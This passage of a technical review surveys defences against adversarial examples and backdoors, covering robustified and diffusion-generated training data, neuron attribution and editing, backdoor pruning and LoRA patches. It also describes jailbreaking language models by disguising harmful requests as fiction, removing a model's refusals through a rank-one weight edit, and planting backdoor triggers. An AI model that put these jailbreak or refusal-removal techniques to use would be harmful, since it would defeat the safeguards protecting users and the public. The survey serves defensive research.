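| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
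| Ordinary, images built with a non-robust network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The third row is a control. The same procedure gave almost no robustness when g came from a network with only ordinary training, so the gain came from the robust network's features and not simply from altering the images. The method still requires adversarial training once to obtain the robust network, and the network trained on the altered images is much less robust than the original.

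In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. Most of the new labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on this data classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns. The result also makes it more plausible that DRL's networks use perturbations as clues.

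Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability is a property of the data as well as of the training method. Later tests weakened the evidence from the robustified images. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, looked for a data set that would make ordinary training robust without first training a robust network. They used kernel regression, a method whose predictions follow directly from the training inputs X and labels Y:

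$$\hat f(x)=K(x,X)^{\top}K(X,X)^{-1}Y$$

Here K measures the similarity between inputs, and the chosen version approximates an extremely wide neural network. Because the formula contains the training data explicitly, one can compute how each training pixel affects the loss on attacked images and adjust the pixels to lower that loss. A model trained on 5,000 optimised images of handwritten digits reached 96.31% accuracy on clean images and 76.62% under PGD.

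This robustness was largely illusory. The trained models had almost no gradient with respect to the input, so PGD had little to follow, much as with the thermometer encoding in the first section. Attacks that did not rely on gradients succeeded. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained on the robustified images of Ilyas and colleagues, once the permitted perturbation was large enough. Ilyas and colleagues had run PGD for up to 2,500 steps and tried a second attack, but both attacks rely on gradients.

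Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also found only limited robustness when they used AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks with no settings to choose. To test whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classification, they trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with four methods, three of which learn from images without labels. They then compared the accuracy with that of training on the original images. In the worst of the four cases, robust images retained 79.1% of the original accuracy and non-robust images 30.7%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training, and that the data are not the only source of vulnerability.

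*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for causes other than non-robust features. If both kinds exist, cleaning the data can remove only the first. Adversarial training can reduce both because it attacks the current weights at each step, whatever caused their weaknesses.

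### Artificial images

Adversarial training benefits greatly from additional images because, in theory, robustness requires a lot of data. Labelled photographs are limited, so researchers turned to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then produce a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, generated extra training images with EDM, a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. EDM generates images for a requested class, so each image comes with a label. To obtain one million images, they generated five million and kept the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They then trained the network on adversarial versions of the original and generated images, mixed in a fixed ratio in every batch. With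 one million generated images, an epoch contained 15,000 original images and 35,000 generated ones, so it took no longer than an epoch on the 50,000 originals.

The table compares their results with earlier ones under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel by at most eight brightness levels. WRN-70-16 is a larger version of WRN-28-10, and DDPM is an older diffusion model.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
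|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | None | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million (DDPM) | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million (EDM) | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| WRN-70-16 | 5 million (EDM) | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million (EDM) | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-28-10 | 100 million (DDPM) | 2,000 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million (EDM) | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
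| WRN-28-10 | 20 million (EDM) | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-28-10 | 50 million (EDM) | 1,600 | 92.27% | 67.17% |

The 70.69% result was a record in 2023, and the network's clean accuracy was close to that of an ordinarily trained network. With better images, the network also needed fewer of them. On WRN-28-10, one million images from EDM gave the same robust accuracy as 100 million from DDPM, although people cannot see a difference between the two models' images.

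The effect of quantity alone is harder to judge because the larger data sets also came with longer training. On WRN-28-10, 20 million images and 2,400 epochs did slightly better than 50 million images and 1,600 epochs. Some of the apparent benefit of more images therefore probably comes from longer training.

The generator's training data also matter. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, robust accuracy rose only from 21.56% to 23.40% when EDM was trained on TinyImageNet. With the same number of generated images and epochs, it reached 31.30% when EDM was trained on ImageNet, the much larger dataset from which TinyImageNet is drawn. In that case, the generated images added information from real photographs outside the classifier's training set.

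Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the limits of this approach by training networks of different sizes on large sets of artificial CIFAR-10 images. As summarised by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, they found that robust accuracy rises with the size of both the network and the data set but levels off near 90%. One reason is that the perturbation changes some images so much that people misclassify them too. These images are invalid, and no defence should be expected to recover their original labels. They also found that better images make training more efficient, while poor ones limit the benefit of scale.

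More recent work uses the generator itself as well as its images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) keeps the sets of 1, 20 and 50 million artificial images that Wang and colleagues released and adds Diffusion Representation Alignment, which uses the frozen diffusion model while the classifier trains. The paper reports consistent improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The ImageNet experiments use four million images generated for the paper.

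### More ordinary data

Collecting more ordinary data would be simpler than generating attacks, if it made networks robust by itself. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 existing image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks included random colour changes, translucent geometric masks, inserted objects, corruptions such as blur, and artistic versions of the same objects. The attack success rate counted only images that the model had classified correctly before the change. Averaged over six categories of attack, it followed

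$$\text{success rate}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

A tenfold increase in data is associated with a fall of about three percentage points. The fitted line falls from about 36% for the smallest training set to 23% for the largest.

Most of this seems to come from model size, because larger models usually train on more data. When the team fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data accounted for 0.46 points and a tenfold increase in model size for 12.53. Over the whole range of data set sizes, the effect of data amounts to about two points.

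The choice of images may matter more than their number. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web did almost as well. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of careful selection.

The attacks applied the same kinds of alteration to every model, without using gradients or searching for the worst change to a particular image, so the results describe typical failures. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based attacks might scale differently. The accuracy of ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks falls to zero under white-box attacks, which gives little reason to expect that more ordinary data would be enough to defend against them.

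The same team also fine-tuned all the weights of a standard network, ResNet-50, for three epochs on ImageNet, with geometric masks over half of the training images. The fine-tuned network could handle masks of new shapes, sizes and orientations, but not new colours. Six people identified more than 93% of masked images at every level of opacity, so the images were still recognisable.

### Adversarial prompts as training data

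For a language model, the data-centric loop starts with a collection of requests that the model should refuse. An attacker, who may be a person, a search program or another language model, rewrites each request until the current model complies, for example by presenting a request for malware as part of a novel. The developer pairs each successful prompt with the answer the model should have given, usually a refusal, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. The attacker then attacks the updated model, and the developer adds any new successful prompts to the data.

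Fine-tuning raises the probability of the wanted answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For an adversarial prompt x′ and a wanted answer with tokens a₁ to a_T, the loss is

$$L(\theta,x',a)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\left(a_t\mid x',a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}\right)$$

If the developer trained only on these pairs, the model could lower the loss by refusing everything. The training data therefore also need harmless prompts with helpful answers, preferably including some that resemble the attacks, such as a genuine request for help with a novel about hackers. These prompts serve the same purpose as clean images in a classifier's training set, and refusing them is equivalent to a loss of clean accuracy.

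Adversarial training against jailbreaks is formally the same problem as adversarial training for images, but the inner search for successful attacks is much harder. The search can adjust a pixel's value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but it has to change a prompt one whole token at a time. Jailbreaks also have no natural equivalent of the limit of eight brightness levels, since they can be any text of any length. A developer can collect thousands of successful prompts that cover only a few kinds of jailbreak.

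Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) examined how scale affects attack and defence. According to the summary by Zimmerli and colleagues, larger language models are not consistently more robust than smaller ones. For a model of a given size, additional computation currently helps the attacker more than the defender, but larger models benefit more from computation spent on defence. Mądry and colleagues had found that size also matters in image classifiers, where only large enough networks could make use of strong adversarial examples.

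## Locating and editing internal units

Unlike retraining, editing requires the defender to find the weakness first. Researchers have several ways to measure how much a unit contributes to an attack, and these can identify different units in the same network. An edit that stops an attack on one input can also make another input easier to attack.

### Measuring a unit's contribution

The two-weight classifier from the first section is small enough for the measures to be compared by hand. Its weights are (2, −1), so its units are a₁ = 2x₁ and a₂ = −x₂, and its score is the sum of their activations. On the clean input (0.3, 0.2), the activations are 0.6 and −0.2. On the adversarial input (0.1, 0.4), they are 0.2 and −0.4, which lowers the score from 0.4 to −0.2.

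Neuron sensitivity is the simplest measure. It compares a unit's activation before and after the attack:

$$s_u=\mathbb{E}\left|a_u(x+\delta)-a_u(x)\right|$$

For this input, the sensitivity is 0.4 for the first unit and 0.2 for the second. Once the defender has the adversarial examples, two runs per input are enough to measure the sensitivity of every unit in the network. But a unit can change a lot without affecting the network's answer.

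Kulkarni and Weng measured the size and direction of such changes in five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. They identified the neurons in one layer that mattered most to each class, then ran a 50-step PGD attack. When the attack succeeded, activation fell by 33% on average in the neurons important to the correct class and rose by 33% in those important to the wrongly predicted class. When the attack failed, activation in the correct class's neurons fell by 48%, so a defender could not have identified the successful attacks by looking only for the largest drop.

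Gradient attribution takes the effect on the output into account. Let m be the quantity to protect, such as the score of the correct class. The attribution of unit u is

$$g_u=a_u\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_u}$$

The derivative is the rate at which m changes with the activation, and multiplying it by the activation applies this rate to the unit's whole output. *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations* uses this formula, with the network's confidence in its predicted class as m, and calls the result neuron influence. One forward and one backward pass give the values for all units. In the example, both derivatives are 1, so the attributions on the adversarial input are 0.2 and −0.4, and only the second unit lowers the score.

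A derivative describes only the effect of small changes, so it can be misleading in a deep network. If a unit's effect levels off at high activations, its derivative there is near zero, and the unit looks unimportant even if removing it would change the answer. Integrated gradients refines this approach by averaging the derivative over several points between a reference value and the actual activation.

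Ablation avoids the approximation by setting the unit to zero and running the network again. Activation patching also runs the network again, but gives the unit the activation it had on the clean input:

$$d_u=m\left(x+\delta;\ a_u\leftarrow 0\right)-m(x+\delta),\qquad p_u=m\left(x+\delta;\ a_u\leftarrow a_u(x)\right)-m(x+\delta)$$

The adversarial input scores −0.4 with the first unit ablated and 0.2 with the second ablated, so ablation points to the second unit. Patching points to the first, because restoring its clean activation raises the score to 0.2, while restoring the second unit's clean activation raises it only to 0. Both methods need a separate run for every unit.

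Setting a unit to zero may give it a value it rarely has in normal use. The network can then fail because it is in an unfamiliar state, not because the unit was important. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem in language models by comparing ablation of the units ranked most important with an ablation of the same size on the units ranked least important. Damage from ablation in general affects both and cancels out in the difference.

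Neither ablation nor patching works well when units can replace each other. Suppose that an attack can succeed through either of two units. Removing one leaves the attack working, so ablation gives both a value of zero. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, solve this by averaging a unit's contribution over every combination of the other units:

$$\phi_u=\sum_{S\subseteq U\setminus\{u\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{u\})-v(S)\right]$$

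Here U is the set of all n units, and v(S) is the value of m when the units in S keep their activations and the others take a reference value. If v is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, each of the two interchangeable units adds 1 to v when the other is at its reference value and 0 otherwise, so both have a Shapley value of 0.5.

Calculating exact Shapley values for 20 units involves more than a million combinations. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses Deep SHAP, which approximates all the values in a single backward pass by treating each non-linear step of the network as linear between the reference activation and the actual one.

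The table gives the results for the two-weight classifier on the adversarial input.

| Measure | First unit | Second unit | Unit singled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of activation under attack | −0.4 | −0.2 | First |
| Gradient attribution | 0.2 | −0.4 | Second |
| Change in score after ablation | −0.2 | 0.4 | Second |
| Change in score after patching | 0.4 | 0.2 | First |
| Shapley value, reference zero | 0.2 | −0.4 | Second |
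| Shapley value, reference clean input | −0.4 | −0.2 | First |

Patching and ablation disagree because they use different reference values. The attack did more damage through the first unit, which has the larger weight, when measured against the clean input, but only the second unit lowers the score when measured against zero. Both results are correct, but they suit different edits. If a defender followed the patching result and zeroed the first unit, the weights would be (0, −1) and the model would misclassify even the clean input. Ablation is the better guide here because it performs the same operation as the edit.

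### What each edit does to other inputs

An edit that protects one input can expose another. As the second section showed, zeroing the second weight makes (0.3, 0.2) safe. The input's worst-case score, the lowest that a permitted attack can reach, rises from −0.2 to 0.2. The same edit exposes (0.05, −0.6), another input from class A. The original classifier gives this input a score of 0.7 and a worst-case score of 0.1, so no permitted attack succeeds. After the edit, its score is 0.1 and its worst-case score is −0.3, so a permitted attack can succeed. The effects differ because the second unit lowered the first input's score but supplied 0.6 of the second input's 0.7.

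Other edits have the same problem here, as the table shows.

| Edit | Weights | (0.3, 0.2): score | (0.3, 0.2): worst case | (0.05, −0.6): score | (0.05, −0.6): worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −1) | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Zeroing | (2, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Rescaling by a quarter | (2, −0.25) | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.2 |
| Sign flip | (2, 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
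| Rank-one update | (2.24, −0.06) | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.31 |

No value of the second weight protects both inputs, because the first input needs a weight above −0.5 and the second needs one below −0.75. Retraining both weights would not help either, since no pair of weights protects both inputs. Adding a constant of 0.3 to every score would protect them, but could cause inputs from class B to be misclassified.

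Pruning extends zeroing to many units and removes them permanently. The defender chooses the units from the top of a ranking or by optimising a mask that assigns each unit a value between 0 and 1. A defender can also mask units while the network runs, and the masked units can then differ between inputs. Switching off attention heads in a toxicity classifier is a version of this in which the same heads are off for every input.

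A sign flip is more drastic because it reverses a unit's contribution. AI-Lancet, one of the methods Sun and colleagues compared with their own, repairs networks this way. In their test on VGG13, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it removed one backdoor completely but reduced clean accuracy by 72%.

Rescaling a unit keeps part of its contribution. A defender can rescale it permanently or only when a detector detects an attack. The second option limits the loss of performance on ordinary inputs.

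A rank-one update changes how a whole layer responds to one pattern of activations. Let W be the layer's weights, k the pattern that reaches the layer under attack, and v the output that the layer should give instead:

$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

For the pattern k, the edited layer gives exactly v. For any pattern perpendicular to k it gives the same output as before, and for all others the change is proportional to their overlap with k. In the example, k is the adversarial input (0.1, 0.4) and v is a score of 0.2. The input (0.05, −0.6) overlaps with k, so its score changes as well. Wide layers have room for many patterns that barely overlap, so the same update can be more selective there. (Attribution-guided rank-one rectification combines this kind of update with gradient attribution.)

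Attackers who have the weights can edit them too. According to Eswar and colleagues, earlier researchers traced a language model's refusals to a single direction in its activations and stopped the refusals by removing that direction with a rank-one edit.

### Masking neurons in image classifiers

Kulkarni and Weng based a defence on their finding that successful attacks shift activation from the correct class's neurons to those of another class. They first rank the neurons in the layer before the output by their importance to each class. In the more accurate of their two rankings, the importance of neuron j to class c is the average drop in the score of c when they mask j:

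$$\Delta_c^{[j]}=\mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,c}\left[f_c(x)-f_c^{[j]}(x)\right]$$

The classifier then processes each input twice. The first pass gives a provisional label. In the second, the defence keeps the neurons most important to that label and masks the rest, so an attack has fewer ways to raise the score of another class. In a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, it keeps 50 of 512 neurons.

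If an attack fools the first pass, the provisional label is wrong and the mask keeps the neurons of the wrong class. Kulkarni and Weng therefore add random noise to the input in the first pass, which can undo a finely tuned perturbation.

They also designed an adaptive evaluation that targets this weakness. It combines nine attacks and counts the defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds. Six generate their perturbations on the undefended network to fool the first pass. Another attacks the defended network directly and averages its gradients over 20 draws of the noise. The table shows the results for a WideResNet-34-10, a larger convolutional network that had already undergone adversarial training.

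| Neurons kept | Noise in first pass | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under all nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 85.36% | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| 50 random neurons per class | Yes | 85.33% | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| 50 most important per class | No | 85.33% | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| 50 most important per class | Yes | 85.17% | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Random masks do not improve robustness, so the ranking contains useful information. Masking without noise appears to add 2.4 points under AutoAttack alone, but this gain disappears under the adaptive evaluation, where masking with noise still adds 1.8 points. Across the 11 networks tested on three data sets, masking with noise added between 0.8 and 3.0 points, and nearly all of the robustness came from the earlier adversarial training.

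### Correcting the input with the help of neurons

The purification method in *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations* is called Neuron-level Inverse Perturbation (NIP). It needs only clean images to prepare:

1. Compute the influence of every neuron in one late layer and select the five highest and the five lowest.
2. Find the change to the image that would strengthen the five highest and weaken the five lowest, and store it.
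3. Store a description of which neurons fell in between, since attacks disturb these least.
4. For each new input, find the stored change whose description matches best, scale it to the input and add it.
5. Classify the altered input.

NIP's reported success rates are very high. For example, with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, it corrected about 98% of adversarial examples on average across 13 attacks, and clean accuracy rose from 91.24% to 92.59%. The attacks targeted the undefended classifier, so the evaluation was static.

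The paper also tests two adaptive attacks. One keeps the neurons' influence close to its values on the clean image, and the other disturbs the in-between neurons so that NIP selects an unsuitable correction. They succeeded on 14% to 31% of images, depending on the network. However, according to the paper's formulas, both attacks maximise the loss of the undefended classifier rather than the loss after correction. An attack that followed the gradient through the whole defended system, like those of Athalye and colleagues, could do considerably better than 31% against NIP, particularly since the underlying networks had only ordinary training.

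### Repairing weights with Shapley values

Sun and colleagues' method, SHARPEN, changes the network's weights directly. It ranks the layers by their Deep SHAP values, then ranks the neurons within the most suspicious layers. In a sensitivity test on a backdoored network, changing 20 neurons gave the best results.

SHARPEN finds new weights for these neurons with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that needs no gradients of the network. The search draws a group of random weight changes, tries each in the network, and shifts its next draws towards those that scored best. It also learns which weights should change together. The score for each change combines the attack's remaining success, the loss of clean accuracy, the distance between activations on attacked and ordinary inputs, and the size of the change.

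Sun and colleagues tested SHARPEN on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step and meant to make the classifier output "airplane" on CIFAR-10 or "speed limit 20 km/h" on a set of German traffic signs. SHARPEN reduced the attack success rate by 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and by 99.8% on the traffic signs, and clean accuracy fell by less than 1% on both. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell by only 0.5% when the search changed randomly chosen neurons instead, and by 0.7% when it changed the lowest-ranked neurons.

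Changes to other neurons hardly affected these examples, so the ranking found neurons that mattered to them. But Sun and colleagues generated the examples before the repair and split them into a repair set and a test set. They report no new attack on the repaired network. Mądry and colleagues found that even full retraining on single-step examples can leave a network with no robustness to PGD, so a small edit fitted to such examples may well have the same fault.

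### Backdoors as an easier target

Editing has its most impressive results against backdoors. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang look for neurons that are sensitive to changes in their own weights. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its sum) by 1 + ξ, choosing the values of δ and ξ between −ε and ε that most increase the loss on clean images.

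Backdoored networks fail sooner under this treatment than normal ones, and they mostly output the attacker's target label even without the trigger. Like fine-pruning (described in the second section), Wu and Wang's explanation assumes that backdoor neurons are almost inactive on clean inputs. A modest increase in these neurons' weights and biases can activate them, with much the same effect as the trigger.

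Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses this to select neurons for removal. It gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, collected in m, and looks for the mask that minimises

$$\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights w by its own mask value. The first term keeps the network accurate on clean images, and the second makes it stable when its neurons change. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4, and pruned all neurons with a final mask value below 0.2. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images were enough to fit the mask.

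The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Backdoor attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed pattern) | 99.97% | 5.34% | 0.45% |
| Blend (pattern mixed into the image) | 100.0% | 65.39% | 0.46% |
| Input-aware, one target label | 98.49% | 20.73% | 0.88% |
| Input-aware, many target labels | 92.88% | 32.36% | 0.86% |
| Clean-label | 99.94% | 3.40% | 3.98% |
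| Sinusoidal signal | 94.26% | 0.32% | 0.28% |

On average, ANP reduced clean accuracy by 1.47 points and fine-pruning reduced it by 2.00. All six attacks used the settings from their original papers, so none was adapted to ANP. An attacker who expected pruning could try to train the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use.

SHARPEN also reduced the success of backdoor attacks by 98% to 99% on VGG13, while clean accuracy fell by 1.5% at most. On VGG16, a deeper network, the reduction ranged from 87% to almost 100%, and in one case clean accuracy fell by 11%. However, in the procedure that Sun and colleagues describe for backdoors, the method finds the faulty neurons by comparing the network with its version from before the attack, and a defender who had that version could use it instead of repairing the attacked one.

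These results are weak evidence about ordinary adversarial examples, because a backdoor is an addition to a network that works without it. Suppose an attacker gives the two-weight classifier a third input that is always 0 in ordinary data, with a weight of −5. The input (0.3, 0.2, 0) still scores 0.4, but if the attacker sets the third input to 1, the score falls to −4.6. Zeroing the third weight removes the backdoor and leaves the score of every ordinary input unchanged. The second weight can't be removed in the same way, because the classifier needs it for inputs such as (0.05, −0.6).

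Ordinary adversarial examples resemble the second case. Ilyas and colleagues showed that these examples can exploit patterns that also help the network classify clean images, and the observations of Szegedy and colleagues suggest that such patterns may be spread over many neurons. An attacker who makes adversarial examples can also wait until the defender has edited the network and then search it for remaining weaknesses, whereas a backdoor attacker has to choose a trigger during training, before the editing begins.

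This difference shows in results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. ANP lowered the success rate of backdoor attacks by an average of 96 percentage points, while masking by class importance raised the worst-case accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers by 0.9 to 1.7 points.

### Lettering and patches

The mechanism of some attacks on trained networks is easier to identify than that of a faint perturbation. In a typographic attack, a misleading word written on an object or in an image can fool CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, because CLIP has learned to recognise written words. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) describes Dyslexify, a defence that requires no fine-tuning. It ablates the attention heads that pass information about lettering to the part of CLIP that summarises the image. An adaptive attacker would look for lettering or other patterns that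 reach the summary through the remaining heads. The edit may also be unsuitable for tasks in which CLIP needs to recognise text.

Horiba and colleagues tried a similar idea on robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce the robot's movements. An adversarial patch, a small printed pattern in the camera's view, can make these movements go wrong. To find the units that respond to the patch, the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activations down into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. They then added and removed the patch and picked the feature whose activation most consistently tracked its presence.

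While the robot is working, a simple linear detector reads the policy's activations. If it reports a patch, the defence subtracts part of the feature:

$$\tilde h=h-g\,\lambda\,z\,d$$

Here h is the activation vector, z and d are the feature's strength and direction, λ sets how much of the feature to remove, and g is 1 if the detector reports a patch and 0 otherwise. The policy's weights stay the same. The table shows how often two policies completed their tasks, with 500 attempts per setting in the main tests. In the intermittent attacks, the patch appeared for 3 or 10 short intervals.

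| Policy | Patch | No defence | Suppression when detected | Constant suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| π0.5 | 3 intervals | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| π0.5 | 10 intervals | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |
| π0.5 | Always visible | 12.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| SmolVLA | None | 41.4% | 36.6% | 19.0% |
| SmolVLA | 3 intervals | 18.6% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| SmolVLA | 10 intervals | 6.2% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
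| SmolVLA | Always visible | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Only the gain from 26.0% to 32.4% is much larger than chance variation. In that setting, a perfect detector gave 29.2%, less than the real detector, which shows how much the figures can vary. The gains were far greater with a patch showing a robot gripper, which raised the failure rate even though it had not been optimised. When that patch appeared ten times, the defence increased the success rate from 4.4% to 33.6%.

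Suppression made the results slightly worse when the patch stayed in view, which is the more demanding test. This may be because Horiba and colleagues chose the feature for being active when the patch was present, and such a feature is not necessarily the main cause of the robot's errors. They optimised the adversarial patches against the undefended policies and did not test an adaptive attack. An attacker could optimise a new patch that also avoids triggering the detector.

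### Whether the located unit is the one to edit

Even a correct diagnosis may not show where to intervene. In experiments on editing facts in language models, Hase and others (2023) found that the layers where a fact appeared to be stored were not reliably the best layers to edit. The two-weight classifier has the same problem, since patching identifies the first unit but the useful edit is to the second.

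Some evidence from the defences above supports the objection. The NIP paper reports that correcting the neurons' activations directly worked less well than changing the input. It attributes this to the activations differing greatly between attacks, whereas pixel values always stay within the same range. SHARPEN's control experiment is evidence against the objection, because the search succeeded with the top-ranked neurons and failed with random ones. However, the random neurons could come from any layer, so the ranking might have helped only by finding the right layers.

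Eswar and colleagues tested this possibility in language models, using the rows of weight matrices as units. Each row produces one output of a layer, so it corresponds to a neuron. They first compared methods of ranking rows by importance to ordinary text. For each method, they zeroed the 30% of rows ranked least important in the open model Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Perplexity was 98 with rankings from integrated gradients and about 140,000 with rankings by average activation, so the activation ranking had placed many essential rows among the least important.

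The ranking by average activation was almost the same with 8 sample texts as with 128 (a rank correlation of 0.994). Rankings from integrated gradients varied more, with a correlation of 0.965. A defender therefore cannot treat the stability of a diagnosis as evidence that it is correct.

The next test was closer to a defence. The team tried to make instruction-following models refuse harmful requests by zeroing rows:

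1. Take pairs of matched harmful and harmless prompts.
2. For each prompt, compare the scores of words that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", with those of words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure".
3. Use an attribution method to find the rows that favour compliance on harmful prompts more than on harmless ones.
4. Lower the rank of rows that matter to ordinary text.
5. Zero the highest-ranked rows.

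For prompts about hate and crime, zeroing about 1–2% of the rows in Llama-3.1-8B was enough to raise refusals of hateful requests from 49% to more than 80%, while the edited models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. As a control, the team zeroed the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer. In that run, the model refused 81% of hateful requests with the located rows zeroed and 27% with the random rows zeroed. For medical requests, the figures were 77% and 0.3%. The choice of rows within a layer therefore matters, not just the choice of layer.

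But no single set of rows was responsible. Two attribution methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (which distributes the output score backwards through the layers), both succeeded, though only 3–6% of all the rows they listed were on both lists. The better method also varied by model. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, while results on the two larger ones were evenly split.

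This answers part of the objection. The experiment shows that locating can find rows that are much better to edit than random rows in the same layers, but not that they are the best rows to edit. Eswar and colleagues claim that the located rows are sufficient to produce refusals, and explicitly do not claim that they are necessary.

Finding one set of rows that makes a model refuse is enough to produce refusals, but a defender facing an attacker who can search again has to close every route by which the attack can succeed. If vulnerabilities are as redundant as refusals, an edit to one set of units will stop the known attack and leave others open. The test prompts in this study came from fixed collections, and nobody optimised them against the edited models.

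The edits also did considerable damage. On a harder set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits against hate and crime lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal requests, the team had to zero more rows, and when about 10% were zeroed, the models could no longer solve the mathematics problems at all. Eswar and colleagues describe the edited models as diagnostic and unsuitable for deployment.

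## Defences that use attack data on selected parts of the network

Most mixed defences use a diagnosis to choose which part of the network to attack or update. Training on attack data often helps by itself, so an improvement over the undefended network does not show that the diagnosis was correct or necessary. Testing this requires a control, such as applying the same training to randomly chosen units.

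### A small update without a diagnosis

A defence that makes a small update without locating anything is a useful baseline. Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025), in *Elytra*, propose such updates as security patches for the image classifiers in self-driving cars. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method for fine-tuning large networks. LoRA freezes a matrix of weights W, trains two much thinner matrices A and B, and adds their product to W:

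$$W'=W+AB,\qquad A\in\mathbb{R}^{u\times r},\quad B\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times v}$$

With u = v = 1,000 and r = 16, training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Every weight in W can still change, but only through changes that A and B can produce together. LoRA therefore reduces the number of trained values without selecting particular units.

Neddo and colleagues fine-tuned two image transformers, with 86 and 88 million weights, to recognise traffic signs. They then attacked them in five ways and trained a separate patch for each attack on the images it produced. The patch for AutoAttack raised the smaller network's accuracy under that attack from 73.65% to 97.92%, and its clean accuracy from 97.74% to 98.99%. When the team fine-tuned the network's own weights instead, it matched the patch only by leaving all but one layer trainable.

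These figures probably overstate the protection. Each patch trains on a fixed set of images made by attacking the original weights. Neddo and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, but the theorem concerns the worst input for the current weights, and the weights change with the first training step. The test images also seem to come from attacks on the unpatched networks, which would mean the patched networks were never attacked directly. An undefended network kept 73.65% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is suspicious because strong white-box attacks usually leave such networks with almost none.

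Even so, the experiment shows that a small update can fit stored attack data almost perfectly without any theory of why the network is vulnerable. Training all five patches separately and averaging them reduced the smaller network's clean accuracy to 59.30%. Training each patch on top of the previous ones avoided this, and both networks then scored above 98% on every attack.

### Choosing which parameters to fine-tune

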